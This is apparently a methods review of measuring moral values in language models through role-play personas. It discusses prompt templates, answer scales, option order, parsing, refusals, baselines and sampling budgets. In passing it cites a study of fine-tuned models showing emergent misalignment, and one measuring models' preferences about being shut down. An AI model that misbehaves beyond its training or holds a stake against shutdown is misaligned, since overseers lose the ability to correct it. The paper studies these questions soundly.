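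A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 differed on average by only about one percentage point between two settings. But of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it got 58% wrong in at least one other. Some of this was chance, since two of the three temperatures allow random variation.

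The personas with the highest and lowest accuracy also changed between a stable and an unstable setting. Guerra-Solano and Li changed the persona wording, the task wording and the temperature together between those settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the persona wording. When they varied one feature at a time, the task wording mattered more than the persona wording, and the bare phrase was the most stable persona wording for nearly all models. These results concern factual and reasoning questions. Value items have no correct answer, so their ratings could be more or less sensitive to wording.

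*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 instructions for answering as someone from a given country. One told the model to prefer moderate responses when uncertain, and another told it to be decisive and avoid the middle of the scale. The choice of instruction had a modest effect on the average error against human survey answers, and an instruction that described the task as a social science simulation did best. But average error, like the distance in the Pew task, can stay the same even when the answers change. Instructions to be moderate or decisive are especially risky in a value study, because they tell the model directly how to use the scale.

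Together, these results suggest that a difference keeps its direction when it is large compared with the effect of the wording. For two dimensions, let $D$ be the difference between their mean scores averaged over many wordings, and let $\delta_t$ be the amount that wording $t$ adds to it. A study that uses only wording $t$ observes

$$D_t = D + \delta_t.$$

The sign can reverse only if $\delta_t$ is larger than $D$ and has the opposite sign. In the GPT-4o scores from the first section, Harm is 1.11 points above Purity, so a wording would have to change the gap by more than that to reverse their order. Ingroup is only 0.05 points above Purity, so a slight rewording could reverse their order. A wording can also change the size of a gap without reversing it, so the 1.11 between Harm and Purity should not be treated as exact.

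### The template of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues used one template for all their personas. It begins with "Let's role-play", followed by an instruction to act as the person described and the sentence "Think from the person's perspective." The description then follows in short sentences, such as "You are Muslim" and "Your income level is 10 out of 10". This is a direct prompt that mixes explicit terms with labelled categories. Lutz and colleagues found that the direct format with explicit terms produced more stereotyped writing than names or interviews did.

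The instruction about perspective discourages the model from answering as itself and mentioning the persona only in passing. It may also encourage the model to exaggerate whatever it associates with the description. A researcher could test this by running the same personas with and without the instruction.

The template also contains grammatical errors. It describes the farm owner from Macao as "a Male" who has received "early childhood education education". The word is repeated because the template adds "education" after every education level, and six of the nine levels on the list already end with it. The exceptions are the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels. The repetition would therefore appear mostly in the prompts of less educated personas, so a difference between education groups could partly be a reaction to clumsy text.

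Religion could have a similar problem. The list's entry for non-religious people is "Do not belong to a denomination", and the template puts the entry after "You are". If the software inserted it unchanged, the personas with the lowest Tradition scores also had the most garbled description of religion. The released code should show whether this happened. A capable model can probably work out the meaning, so the effect may be tiny. Still, reading one completed prompt for every value of every attribute would remove the doubt and take little time.

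### Short descriptions and life stories

The farmer's description lists about a dozen facts but leaves out most of what would shape his values, such as whether he prays, why he left Macao and how he became rich. The model has to fill these gaps with whatever it associates with the listed facts.

Abels and colleagues found evidence that such inferences can do harm. They had a language model turn people's survey answers into short descriptive sentences. In one version, they told the model to word the sentences so as to prevent broader conclusions. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not make the person seem conservative in everything. Personas written without this precaution matched human answers significantly worse. The details of the instruction mattered little as long as it included the precaution.

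A longer life story could limit such guesswork by supplying the missing facts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that backstories of several paragraphs, example answers or long conversations may influence a model more strongly than their short list does. They call it "an open question" whether such material would overcome the inertia they observed. Their results therefore support a claim only about short role instructions. A model whose Harm ratings stay the same when the prompt lists a dozen facts might give different ratings when the prompt includes a detailed biography.

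More detail does not reliably make a simulation more accurate, though. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of constructing personas from earlier work, where personas range from crude demographics to rich narratives, using 12 models and 30 tests based on studies of people. The best method depended on the test. One method, Scenario-Primed Personas, substantially improved simulations of behaviour, but its effect on attitude questionnaires varied between models. A value questionnaire is more like the attitude tests, so there is little reason to expect richer personas to help consistently.

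Length is also hard to separate from content. In the election simulations of Li, Chen and colleagues, described in the previous section, longer model-written personas moved the vote to the left, but they also contained new opinions and a more positive tone. A cleaner test would present the same facts as a list and as a connected story. A third version could add more facts from a real person's life. If the ratings changed only in the third version, the likely cause would be the added facts rather than the story format.

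### Why more personas do not remove the effect of a template

Averaging over random personas largely cancels their individual effects, but it cannot cancel the effect of the template, because every persona receives the same one. A simple model of a single rating makes this clear. For persona $i$ in template $t$,

$$y_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + c_{it} + e_{it}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating over all personas and templates, $a_i$ is the persona's own effect, $b_t$ is the template's effect on all personas, $c_{it}$ is any extra effect of this template on this persona, and $e_{it}$ is chance. As the number of personas grows, the averages of $a_i$, $c_{it}$ and $e_{it}$ approach zero. With a single template, $b_t$ is the same in every rating, so the mean rating approaches $\mu + b_t$.

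Suppose the average Harm rating over many reasonable templates is 3.8, and one template raises it by 0.4. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a study that uses this template with 200 personas will find an average of about 4.2, with a standard error of 0.07. With 20,000 personas, the standard error falls to 0.007, but the estimate is still about 0.4 too high. Similarly, Lee and colleagues used the same template for all three of their persona sets, so the close agreement between the sets doesn't show whether the template affected the ratings.

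The remedy is to cross personas with templates by presenting every persona in every template. Differences between the templates' averages then cannot come from a different mix of personas. The invented means below show what such a study might find.

| Dimension | Direct | Interview | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ingroup | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Purity | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

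Harm is well above Purity in all three templates, so this finding does not depend on which of them is used. Ingroup is above Purity in the direct and interview templates and below it in the third-person template. A researcher who used only the direct template would have reported that the model ranks Ingroup above Purity, and with enough personas the difference would have been statistically significant.

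Centring the scores by subtracting the overall mean solves part of the problem. The interview lowers all three dimensions by similar amounts (0.4, 0.3 and 0.4), so centring removes most of this shift. The third-person template lowers Ingroup by 0.4 but leaves Purity unchanged, and centring cannot remove this change in their relative positions.

Crossing also shows whether a gap between groups depends on the wording. On Tradition, Orthodox personas scored 1.84 points higher than non-religious ones when the prompt stated their religion outright. If the gap shrank to one point in an interview format, much of it would have depended on how the prompt presented religion. Such a drop is plausible, given how strongly explicit terms affected the self-descriptions, but Lutz and colleagues varied only race and gender, not religion. Crossing multiplies the number of requests by the number of templates,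 so researchers must weigh extra templates against extra personas and repeats.

An effect common to all the chosen templates will still go unnoticed. For example, every template might make the model answer more dramatically because it is playing someone. Comparing persona answers with a no-persona baseline does not isolate this effect if the baseline prompt also omits the instruction to role-play, because both the role-play and the persona's attributes then change. Guerra-Solano and Li included a condition with no persona and another with the persona "a human". In a value study, the difference between those two conditions would estimate the effect of asking for a role at all, and the difference between "a human" and the detailed personas would estimate the effect of their attributes.

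## Asking the question and recording the answer

Besides the persona description, the prompt contains the question, the answer options and an instruction on how to reply. Every persona receives the same version of these, so averaging over personas does not remove any bias they introduce, just as it does not remove the effect of the persona template.

### One item per prompt or the whole questionnaire

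People fill in a questionnaire from top to bottom and can look back at their earlier answers. Lee and colleagues instead put each item in its own prompt, as did Costa and colleagues, who wanted to keep the order of the items from affecting the ratings. By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the PVQ-40, an older version of Schwartz's questionnaire, in a single prompt and asked for all 40 ratings at once.

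When a single prompt contains several items, the model generates each rating with the earlier ones in its context, so a run of high ratings may raise the next one. Huang and colleagues shuffled the items on every run and ran each version of the prompt ten times. Shuffling doesn't remove these order effects, but it spreads them evenly over the items.

When each item has its own prompt, the model has to construct the persona afresh each time, so the farm owner from Macao may have a different character in each of his thirty answers. The model may portray him as devout when the item is about chastity and as indifferent when it is about God's approval. The model also never has to weigh one value against another, because each prompt contains only one item. This weakens the case for interpreting centred scores as priorities, although they are calculated the same way.

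Separate prompts also cost more, because 200 personas and 30 items take 6,000 requests, compared with 200 when each prompt contains the whole questionnaire. A researcher can run a few dozen personas both ways, with the items in a new random order each time, and check whether the dimensions rank in the same order.

### The items and the answer scale

Adapting a human questionnaire can introduce errors into its items. Lee and colleagues changed the PVQ-RR's sentences about another person into sentences about "you", but at least six of the 57 items kept a stray "him" or "himself". One reads "It is important to you that no one should ever shame him". A model could take "him" to mean another man, which would turn an item about the persona's own reputation into one about protecting somebody else. The question above each sentence is also still how much "that person" is like the respondent, although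 the sentence no longer describes another person. Proofreading the finished prompts would catch these errors, as well as those in the persona template.

The MFQ-30 needs separate answer scales for its relevance items and its agreement items. Costa and colleagues used both, and their agreement scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Lee and colleagues list only the relevance options and count "Extremely relevant" as strong agreement with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society".

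The two scales probably give similar results for that statement, but they can differ when a persona rejects a statement. "Men and women each have different roles to play in society" is an Authority item, and a persona who finds the idea sexist might call it extremely relevant to her moral thinking for that reason. She would score 0 on the agreement scale but 5 on the relevance scale. Each dimension has six items, so this one answer would raise her Authority mean by 0.83 points. Centring would not remove the error, because the error affects disputed statements much more than ones that nearly everyone accepts.

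The simplest check is to score the relevance items and the agreement items separately. If a dimension ranks high only because of its agreement items, the researcher should rerun those items with the proper scale.

### The order of the options

Both questionnaires list their options from lowest to highest. A model that favours the last option, whatever the text beside it, will therefore seem to value everything. Suppose it picks the last option without regard to content with probability $q$, and otherwise gives ratings that average $m$. With the options in the usual order and then reversed, its mean ratings are

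$$M_{\text{usual}} = (1-q)\,m + 5q, \qquad M_{\text{reversed}} = (1-q)\,m.$$

The difference between the two is $5q$, so reversing the options shows how strong the habit is. If $q$ were the same for every item, centring would remove the upward shift, though the gaps between dimensions would still shrink. But a model may well rely more on position when it has no clear answer, which would make $q$ vary between items. In the invented example below, $q$ is 0.1 for Harm and 0.4 for Purity.

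| | Mean without the habit | Usual order | Reversed order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.85 |
| Purity | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Gap** | **1.5** | **0.6** | **2.1** | **1.35** |

Presenting the answer options in both orders brings the gap close to its proper size, but leaves it slightly too small because answers chosen by position pull the average towards the middle of the scale.

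When the options are reordered, an answer may change by chance rather than because of position bias. When Huang and colleagues showed human participants five scenarios a second time with the options rearranged, only 69.4% of the answers matched. A fair test of a model compares how often its answers change between two runs with different option orders and how often they change between two runs with the same order.

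### The order check of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues ran an order check with 60 personas for their revised paper. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the scores in the two orders and call the value orientation stable. The individual scores are less reassuring. The table compares two of them with the range of the main results across seven models and three persona sets.

| Dimension | Main results | Order check, original order | Order check, changed order |
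|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | +0.23 to +0.93 | −0.29 | +0.04 |
| Authority | −0.62 to −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.08 |

The five pairs of dimension scores printed for the check have a correlation of about 0.49, not the reported 0.77. Their rank correlation, which compares only the order of the dimensions and equals 1 when the order is identical, is 0.6. Of the 120 possible orders of five dimensions, 21 give a rank correlation of 0.6 or higher, so chance alone would produce a result this high about one time in six. Lee and colleagues do not state whether they computed 0.77 from dimensions, items or single answers. Computing it from items or single answers could explain the discrepancy, but it would not make the five dimension scores any more stable.

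The shifts are also large compared with other differences in the same study. Fairness shifted by 0.33 and Authority by 0.46, while no model's MFQ-30 scores differed by more than 0.15 between the three main persona sets. Using 60 personas instead of 200 makes chance differences about 1.8 times as large, which would raise 0.15 to about 0.27, still less than either shift.

The original order should reproduce the main results, but it doesn't. Fairness is positive for every model in the main results but negative in the check, and purity shows the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues do not name the model they used for the check, so readers cannot tell which model's main scores it should have matched.

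The paper doesn't make clear what changed between the two conditions. It introduces the check as a test of option order but then describes a change in the order of the items. Its prompt templates contain one item each, so if every prompt starts a new conversation, the order of the items cannot influence the answers. In that case, the shifts must come from chance or a mistake in the analysis. For example, matching the reordered items to the wrong dimensions would pull the scores towards zero, as happened with both Fairness and Authority, but this is only a guess.

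So the check neither supports the claim of stability nor demonstrates an order effect. It would be useful to repeat it with the same personas seeing the options in both orders, and to publish the model's name and the scores for each item.

### Forced choice and free text

Researchers questioned forced choice before they used role-play at scale. In early 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantively different answers to a popular political questionnaire when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and that the answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice. This result is a reason to repeat the comparison on current models, but it doesn't estimate how they would answer, because developers have since replaced the models in the study.

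Lee and colleagues respond to the concern by comparing the no-persona baseline with the persona answers, and they find rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. But both conditions force a choice. Suppose a model would put Fairness above Harm in free text, and the lettered options reverse that order. If they reverse it both with and without a persona, the two rankings agree and their correlation is 1. The high correlations therefore support the claim that personas rarely reorder the answers within this format, but they cannot show how the format affects the answers, because it never varied.

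To find out how the answer format affects the ratings, a researcher has to hold the personas fixed and vary the format. One version would use the six options alone, a second would add "cannot say", and a third would ask for an answer in the persona's own words, which two people would rate without knowing which model or persona gave it. If many personas choose "cannot say" on Purity items and few do on Harm items, the Purity ratings from the first version are partly guesses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed options may miss subtle variations in the answers.

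### Rewording the instructions

Huang and colleagues compared how much the wording of the instructions affects answers to two kinds of question: the PVQ-40 and a set of 15,000 questions based on 3,000 situations from Reddit, such as a dispute between separated parents. Each question in the Reddit set offers four courses of action that express different values. For each task, the researchers wrote a basic prompt and had five language models revise it, which gave five versions, none containing a demographic persona.

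They measured sensitivity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the five versions divided by the mean. It averaged 9.3% for PVQ-40 scores and 2.5% for the scenario choices. For a value with a mean of 4.5 on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6, 9.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.42 points.

Concrete decisions may well be less sensitive to wording than self-ratings are, but the two percentages exaggerate the difference. The revised PVQ-40 prompts changed the answer labels as well as the instructions. One version labels the third option "A little like me" and another labels it "Somewhat aligned with my approach", so part of the 9.3% comes from the answer scale. The scenario results also use far more data, with each value appearing as an option in 6,000 questions, compared with an average of only four items in the PVQ-40. Quirks that affect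 single questions are therefore much more likely to average out in the scenario results. Finally, a coefficient of variation depends on where the scale starts. If the same ratings were recorded from 0 to 5, their mean would be 3.5 and the same spread would come to 12%.

Translation had less effect on the pattern of scores. For each of the ten models, value scores from the English and Chinese versions of the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.95 or higher. This is compatible with the 9.3%, because shifting all values up or down by the same amount does not change the correlation.

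The scenario questions also require the model to choose from listed options, so their stability is not evidence that forced choice is harmless. It also doesn't show whether scenario choices or self-ratings are closer to how a model actually behaves.

### Sampled text or token probabilities

Most researchers let the model write a reply and record the rating it contains. Costa and colleagues did this for all 15 models. For five OpenAI models, they also looked up the probability of each possible digit, which they could do because their prompt asks for the digit first. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7, 4 a probability of 0.2 and 3 a probability of 0.1, its expected rating is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 0.66. This method needs only one request per persona and item instead of many repeats, which reduces the requests per model from 30,000 to 3,000.

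For the smallest models in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series, the researchers compared this method with 50 sampled replies per persona and item at three higher temperatures, and the results agreed well. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. When a digit was missing from that list, the researchers gave it the lowest probability on the list. Setting it to zero instead made almost no difference.

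A more serious limitation is that the method rescales the probabilities of the six digits to add up to 1. If a model would start 95% of its replies with "As an AI" and only 5% with a digit, the calculation uses just the 5% and produces a precise rating for a question the model would nearly always have avoided. Researchers can guard against this by recording the total probability of the digits before rescaling and treating the answer as missing when the total is low. The method also works only with providers that reveal token probabilities.

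Both methods take the rating from the start of the reply, before the model has given any reasons. A model that reasons first may give a different rating. When a reply did not begin with a digit, Costa and colleagues tried again and, if necessary, accepted a rating from later in the text. This was a sensible way to save answers that would otherwise have been lost, but a small share of the ratings therefore followed other text. Marking those ratings in the data would let readers check whether they differ from the rest.

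### From a written reply to a number

Lee and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the chosen option. To validate it, one of them checked its decisions and found that it was right on 54 of the 57 PVQ-RR items and all 32 MFQ-30 items, including the two unscored ones. Four alternative models, including GPT-4, did no better, and a more powerful parser had no significant advantage in a larger comparison on about 800 items.

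This is a reasonable defence of choosing a cheap parser, but the error rate in the main study is still uncertain. Three errors in 57 is a rate of about 5%, which would mean 600 wrong ratings among the 11,400 that one model gives on the PVQ-RR. No errors in 32 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%. The validation also used replies that Claude 3 Haiku wrote without playing a role, while the parser in the study had to read replies from seven models speaking in character, which may be harder to classify. For example, a model playing a devout farmer might answer that feelings matter but God's law matters more, which doesn't clearly match any of the lettered options.

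If parsing errors are random, they hardly affect an average. Replacing 5% of the ratings with random ones would lower a mean of 4.5 to 4.4. Errors matter more in a count of rare answers. If the recorded answer is "Extremely relevant" for 196 of 200 personas, some or all of the four exceptions could be parsing errors, and those exceptions may be what the researcher wants to study.

Errors that mostly go in one direction would be worse. A parser that must always return a letter has to turn a refusal or an "it depends" into a rating, and its choice of letter may be biased, so it should be able to return "no answer". A better validation would have two people label a few hundred persona replies, drawn from every model and from different kinds of personas, and compare the parser's error rates across these groups.

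### Refusals and missing personas

Some replies contain no usable rating, even after several attempts. Whether a rating is missing often depends on the persona. A model may refuse to speak for an extremist but not for a teacher, and the missing answers are then the ones that would have differed most from the rest. Leaving these replies out can therefore bias the result, whereas it would only reduce precision if the gaps were unrelated to the persona.

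Costa and colleagues report that they could not at first read 1,924 replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4 from GPT-4.1, out of 30,000 requests to each. Most of these replies failed to follow the format rather than refusing to answer, and many opened with words such as "As a" before giving a rating. Two of the 100 personas, a researcher who studies moose and a developer of language courses, accounted for 45% of all failed attempts by GPT-4o Mini. Nothing in their descriptions explains this, so a researcher can't predict from the descriptions which personas will cause failures.

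In a few cases a model never gave a valid rating. The researchers then removed the whole persona from that model's results, because their measure of how much ratings vary between personas requires an answer to every item. Under this rule, even a low refusal rate can remove many personas. If each of the 30 items has a 1% chance of going unanswered, independently of the others, the probability that a persona is kept is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. If the chance is 5%, that probability falls to 21%.

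The rule may also leave different models with different sets of personas. Suppose ten of 100 personas are extremists who would rate Harm at 1.5, while the other 90 average 4.0. A model that plays all of them has a mean of 3.75. A model that refuses to play the extremists has a mean of 4.0, because the rule excludes them from its results. It also appears harder to steer, because the personas that would have moved its answers furthest are missing. Here the refusals are themselves a finding about the model, but the exclusion rule hides them.

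Three steps would limit the damage:

- Report the number of missing answers for each model, persona and item.
- Compare models only on the personas that all of them completed, and show the results for the larger sets separately.
- Calculate how far the missing answers could move a mean. If 6% are missing and the rest average 4.0, the complete mean must lie between 3.76, if every missing rating were 0, and 4.06, if every one were 5.

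### The baseline without a persona

A chat model without an assigned persona still has a character, because developers train it to answer as an AI assistant. A question about "your thinking" is then addressed to that assistant. Some models answer it much as a thoughtful person would. Others may respond that they have no moral views, and pick a low or middle option if the prompt requires an answer. Costa and colleagues' baseline scores include an example.

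| Model, no persona | Harm | Fairness | Ingroup | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has by far the lowest Harm score, and it is the only one of the 15 models that rates Purity above Harm. The more likely reason is that its scores come from only a few valid answers, not that the model cares more about chastity and decency than about suffering. The researchers say they computed standard errors across repeated runs, and the standard error for this model's Fairness score is 1.00. Ten runs on a scale from 0 to 5 cannot produce a standard error above 0.83, but two values, 2 and 4, would give a mean of 3.00 and a standard error of exactly 1.00.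 Unless the researchers computed the errors in some other way, most of this model's answers may be missing. The paper does not discuss this.

Such a baseline distorts any measure of steerability. If personas averaged 4.0 on Harm, they would seem to have moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two points and a model with a baseline of 4.11 hardly at all, regardless of how well either model plays a role.

The wording of the baseline prompt also matters. In one of their PVQ-40 prompts, Huang and colleagues ask the model to answer according to how it generally responds to users. In another, they ask it to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its inner state. Both are reasonable versions of "no persona", though the second comes close to assigning one, and this difference may explain part of the 9.3% variation.

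A study can depend less on any one baseline by using several, such as two no-persona prompts and the bare persona "a human", and reporting steerability against each. It should also report the number of valid answers behind each baseline score.

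## How many personas, repeats and wordings to run

Every request costs money, so a researcher has to decide whether to spend the next one on a new persona, on asking an old persona again, or on another wording. The best choice depends on how much each of them contributes to the variation in the ratings. For a single item, the variance of a rating has four parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

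The subscripts match the earlier model of a single rating: $a$ for the persona, $b$ for the wording, $c$ for a wording's extra effect on a particular persona, and $e$ for chance. A persona's effect can also vary by item, since it may raise the rating of one Harm item and leave another unchanged. Psychologists estimate these sources of variation with generalizability theory, which treats the items, wordings and occasions of a measurement as samples from all those the researcher could have used.

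### Why one answer per persona is not enough

If 200 personas each rate an item once, the data can look the same whether the personas have different fixed ratings or share one average and answer at random around it.

Repeats separate the two. With a single wording, the variance between personas is $\sigma_B^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2$. If each persona answers $n$ times, the personas' averages have the variance

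$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{persona averages}) = \sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

The researcher can estimate $\sigma_e^2$ from how much the repeated answers vary around each persona's average, then subtract its share of the observed variance. Two answers to each item are enough, and only some of the personas need to be repeated. Repeating the 30 items once for 50 of the 200 personas adds 1,500 requests to the original 6,000 and produces 1,500 pairs of answers.

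Repeating a question with each persona separates variation between personas from variation within each one, which matters when a model changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) studied models whose fine-tuning had made them misbehave well beyond the task they were trained on. These models' ratings varied more both between personas and within each persona. With one answer per persona, both changes would have appeared as a single increase in spread.

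### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues built their study around this separation. They drew their 100 personas from PersonaHub, one of them a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. For every persona $p$ and item $q$, they calculated the standard deviation $u_{pq}$ of the ten repeated ratings. Robustness is the inverse of the average of these standard deviations over all $P$ personas and $Q$ items:

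$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{u}}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{PQ}\sum_{p,q} u_{pq}.$$

For susceptibility, they averaged each persona's ten ratings and calculated how much these averages varied from persona to persona on each item. They did this within equal-sized groups of personas, then averaged the standard deviations $s_{qg}$ over the $Q$ items and $G$ groups:

$$S = \frac{1}{GQ}\sum_{g,q} s_{qg}.$$

The groups also supply a standard error for $S$, since the researchers can see how much the result varies between them.

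The table shows six of the 15 models. The last two columns show how far chance would inflate the between-persona variance with one answer per persona and with ten, estimated from the published values.

| Model | Robustness | Average within-persona SD | Susceptibility | Inflation, one answer | Inflation, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.306 | 0.70 | 19% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.33 | 0.300 | 0.92 | 11% | 1% |
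| GPT-4o | 9.75 | 0.103 | 0.79 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 0.100 | 1.04 | 1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.078 | 0.66 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.70 | 0.009 | 0.75 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For DeepSeek V3, the within-persona variance is about $0.306^2 = 0.094$ and the between-persona variance about $0.698^2 = 0.487$. Asking each persona only once would add the full 0.094 to the between-persona variance, raising it by 19% and the reported standard deviation from 0.70 to about 0.76. Averaging ten answers per persona reduces the added variance to a tenth of that. The published susceptibility already includes this tenth, but correcting for it barely changes the result.

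These percentages are probably too low, because squaring the average standard deviation gives less than the average variance whenever the noise differs between persona-item pairs. If half of DeepSeek V3's pairs never varied and the other half had a standard deviation of 0.61, the average standard deviation would still be about 0.306, but the inflation with one answer would be 38%. Publishing the average variance alongside $R$ would avoid this problem.

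Claude Sonnet 4.5's robustness of 108 corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.009. When nine of ten ratings agree and the tenth is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.32. The average would therefore be 0.009 if about 3 in 100 persona-item pairs had one such stray rating and the rest had the same rating all ten times. Asking this model ten times instead of once added almost no information.

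Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 across the models. The two lowest values, for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Scout, differ by much less than their standard errors, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's is clearly higher than both. The personas changed the ratings of some concerns far more than others. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was 0.55 for Fairness, 0.63 for Harm and 0.98 for Purity. The models averaged 1.02 on Purity when playing a sceptical statistician and 4.40 when playing a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference between concerns, because the models already rated Fairness and Harm above 4 out of 5 without a persona, leaving little room for a persona to raise them.

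The published values of robustness and susceptibility have a correlation of about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 models. So a model that gives the same persona the same answer every time may still change its answer for another persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gives almost identical ratings when a persona is repeated, but its ratings differ between personas about as much as those of Grok 4, which is among the least robust models.

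An earlier version of the study, with a partly different list of models and rescaled measures, reported a positive correlation of 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.07. That uncertainty covered errors in measuring each model but not the choice of models. With about 15 models, the choice alone gives the correlation a standard error of roughly 0.27. Making 30,000 requests per model made the measurements of each model precise but did not reduce this error.

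### Temperature and token probabilities

The robustness values hold only for a temperature of 0.1. If a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can calculate its ratings at other temperatures from the same scores, without querying the model again. The table shows the results for the earlier example, in which the digit 5 scores one point higher than the digit 4 and the other digits are negligible. If $p$ is the probability of answering 4, the standard deviation of the rating is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

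| Temperature | Probability of answering 4 | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Inverse of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 0.007 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 4.97 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.88 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 4.73 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

At a temperature of 0.1, answers vary noticeably only when a model gives two digits nearly equal probability. Robustness measured at this temperature mostly reflects how often such near-ties occur, and models may rank differently at a temperature of 1. The default settings that Lee and colleagues used may therefore have produced much noisier single answers than the robustness values in the table imply. If the within-persona standard deviation were 0.6 and each persona answered once, chance would inflate a between-persona variance of 0.49 by 73%.

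Temperature also changes the differences between personas. Suppose one persona answers 5 with a probability of 73% and otherwise 4, and another has these probabilities reversed. Their averages differ by 0.46 at a temperature of 1, but by about 1 at a temperature of 0.1, because each persona almost always gives its more likely answer. If both personas are more likely to answer 5, one at 73% and the other at 60%, the same drop in temperature shrinks their difference from 0.13 to about 0.02. A low temperature can exaggerate susceptibility or hide it, so a study should either report results at more than one temperature or use the temperature at which people run the model.

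### How much the wording can contribute

Repeats can't be used to estimate $\sigma_b^2$, because every repeat uses the same wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that grade other models' answers. A grader that always gives the same score to the same prompt has perfect reliability (1.000) across repeats, even if a slightly different instruction would change its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers at a temperature of 0.1 come close to this case.

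Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effects of wording and persona. They tested 13 small open models with five personas, and wrote the persona, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as A to E or 1 to 5) in five equivalent ways each, which gives 3,125 prompts per item. On a 44-item personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, switching between two equivalent prompts moved a model's answer distribution by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Changing the instruction or the option symbols usually had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the item. On some items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation than the personas did, even for models with 14 billion parameters.

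This study probably makes persona research look worse than it is, because larger models seem to follow personas better and five personas are a small sample. Its personas may also have contained little relevant to the traits, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result is a good reason for a value study to vary the instruction and the option symbols, details that many researchers would treat as formalities.

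The share due to wording can also be tiny. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that wording, including its interactions, accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. This figure excludes a fifth prompt that did not ask for an answer letter, so many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. An estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ therefore depends on which prompts the researcher accepts as equivalent. Messing requires equivalent prompts to keep the task, the content and the answer format the same.

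Results may hardly carry over when the format changes as well as the wording. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, with five methods that included forced choices, exchange rates and predictions of the model's own choices. The combination of model, method and outcome accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another, and only 12.4% was common to all methods. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 methods to reach a reliability of 0.80, which is a reason to limit a conclusion to the format that produced it. The estimate is not a target for the number of wordings, because the five methods differ far more than two phrasings of a value item do, and arguably measure different things.

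### Dividing a fixed budget

To plan a study, the researcher can treat wordings as a sample, just like personas. If every one of $P$ personas answers an item in every one of $W$ wordings, $n$ times each, the pooled mean has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{PW} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PWn}.$$

This formula adapts one that Messing uses for test items and prompts. Each term shrinks only when the researcher adds more of whatever causes it. Extra repeats reduce only the last term, which is usually small already because it is divided by the numbers of personas, wordings and repeats.

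In this example, a researcher can make 600 requests per item. The persona and chance variances resemble those of DeepSeek V3, with $\sigma_a^2 = 0.40$, $\sigma_c^2 = 0.09$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.09$. The wording variance is an invented 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2 points. This is cautious, since the five PVQ-40 prompts of Huang and colleagues implied about 0.42.

| Personas | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error of the pooled mean |
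|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
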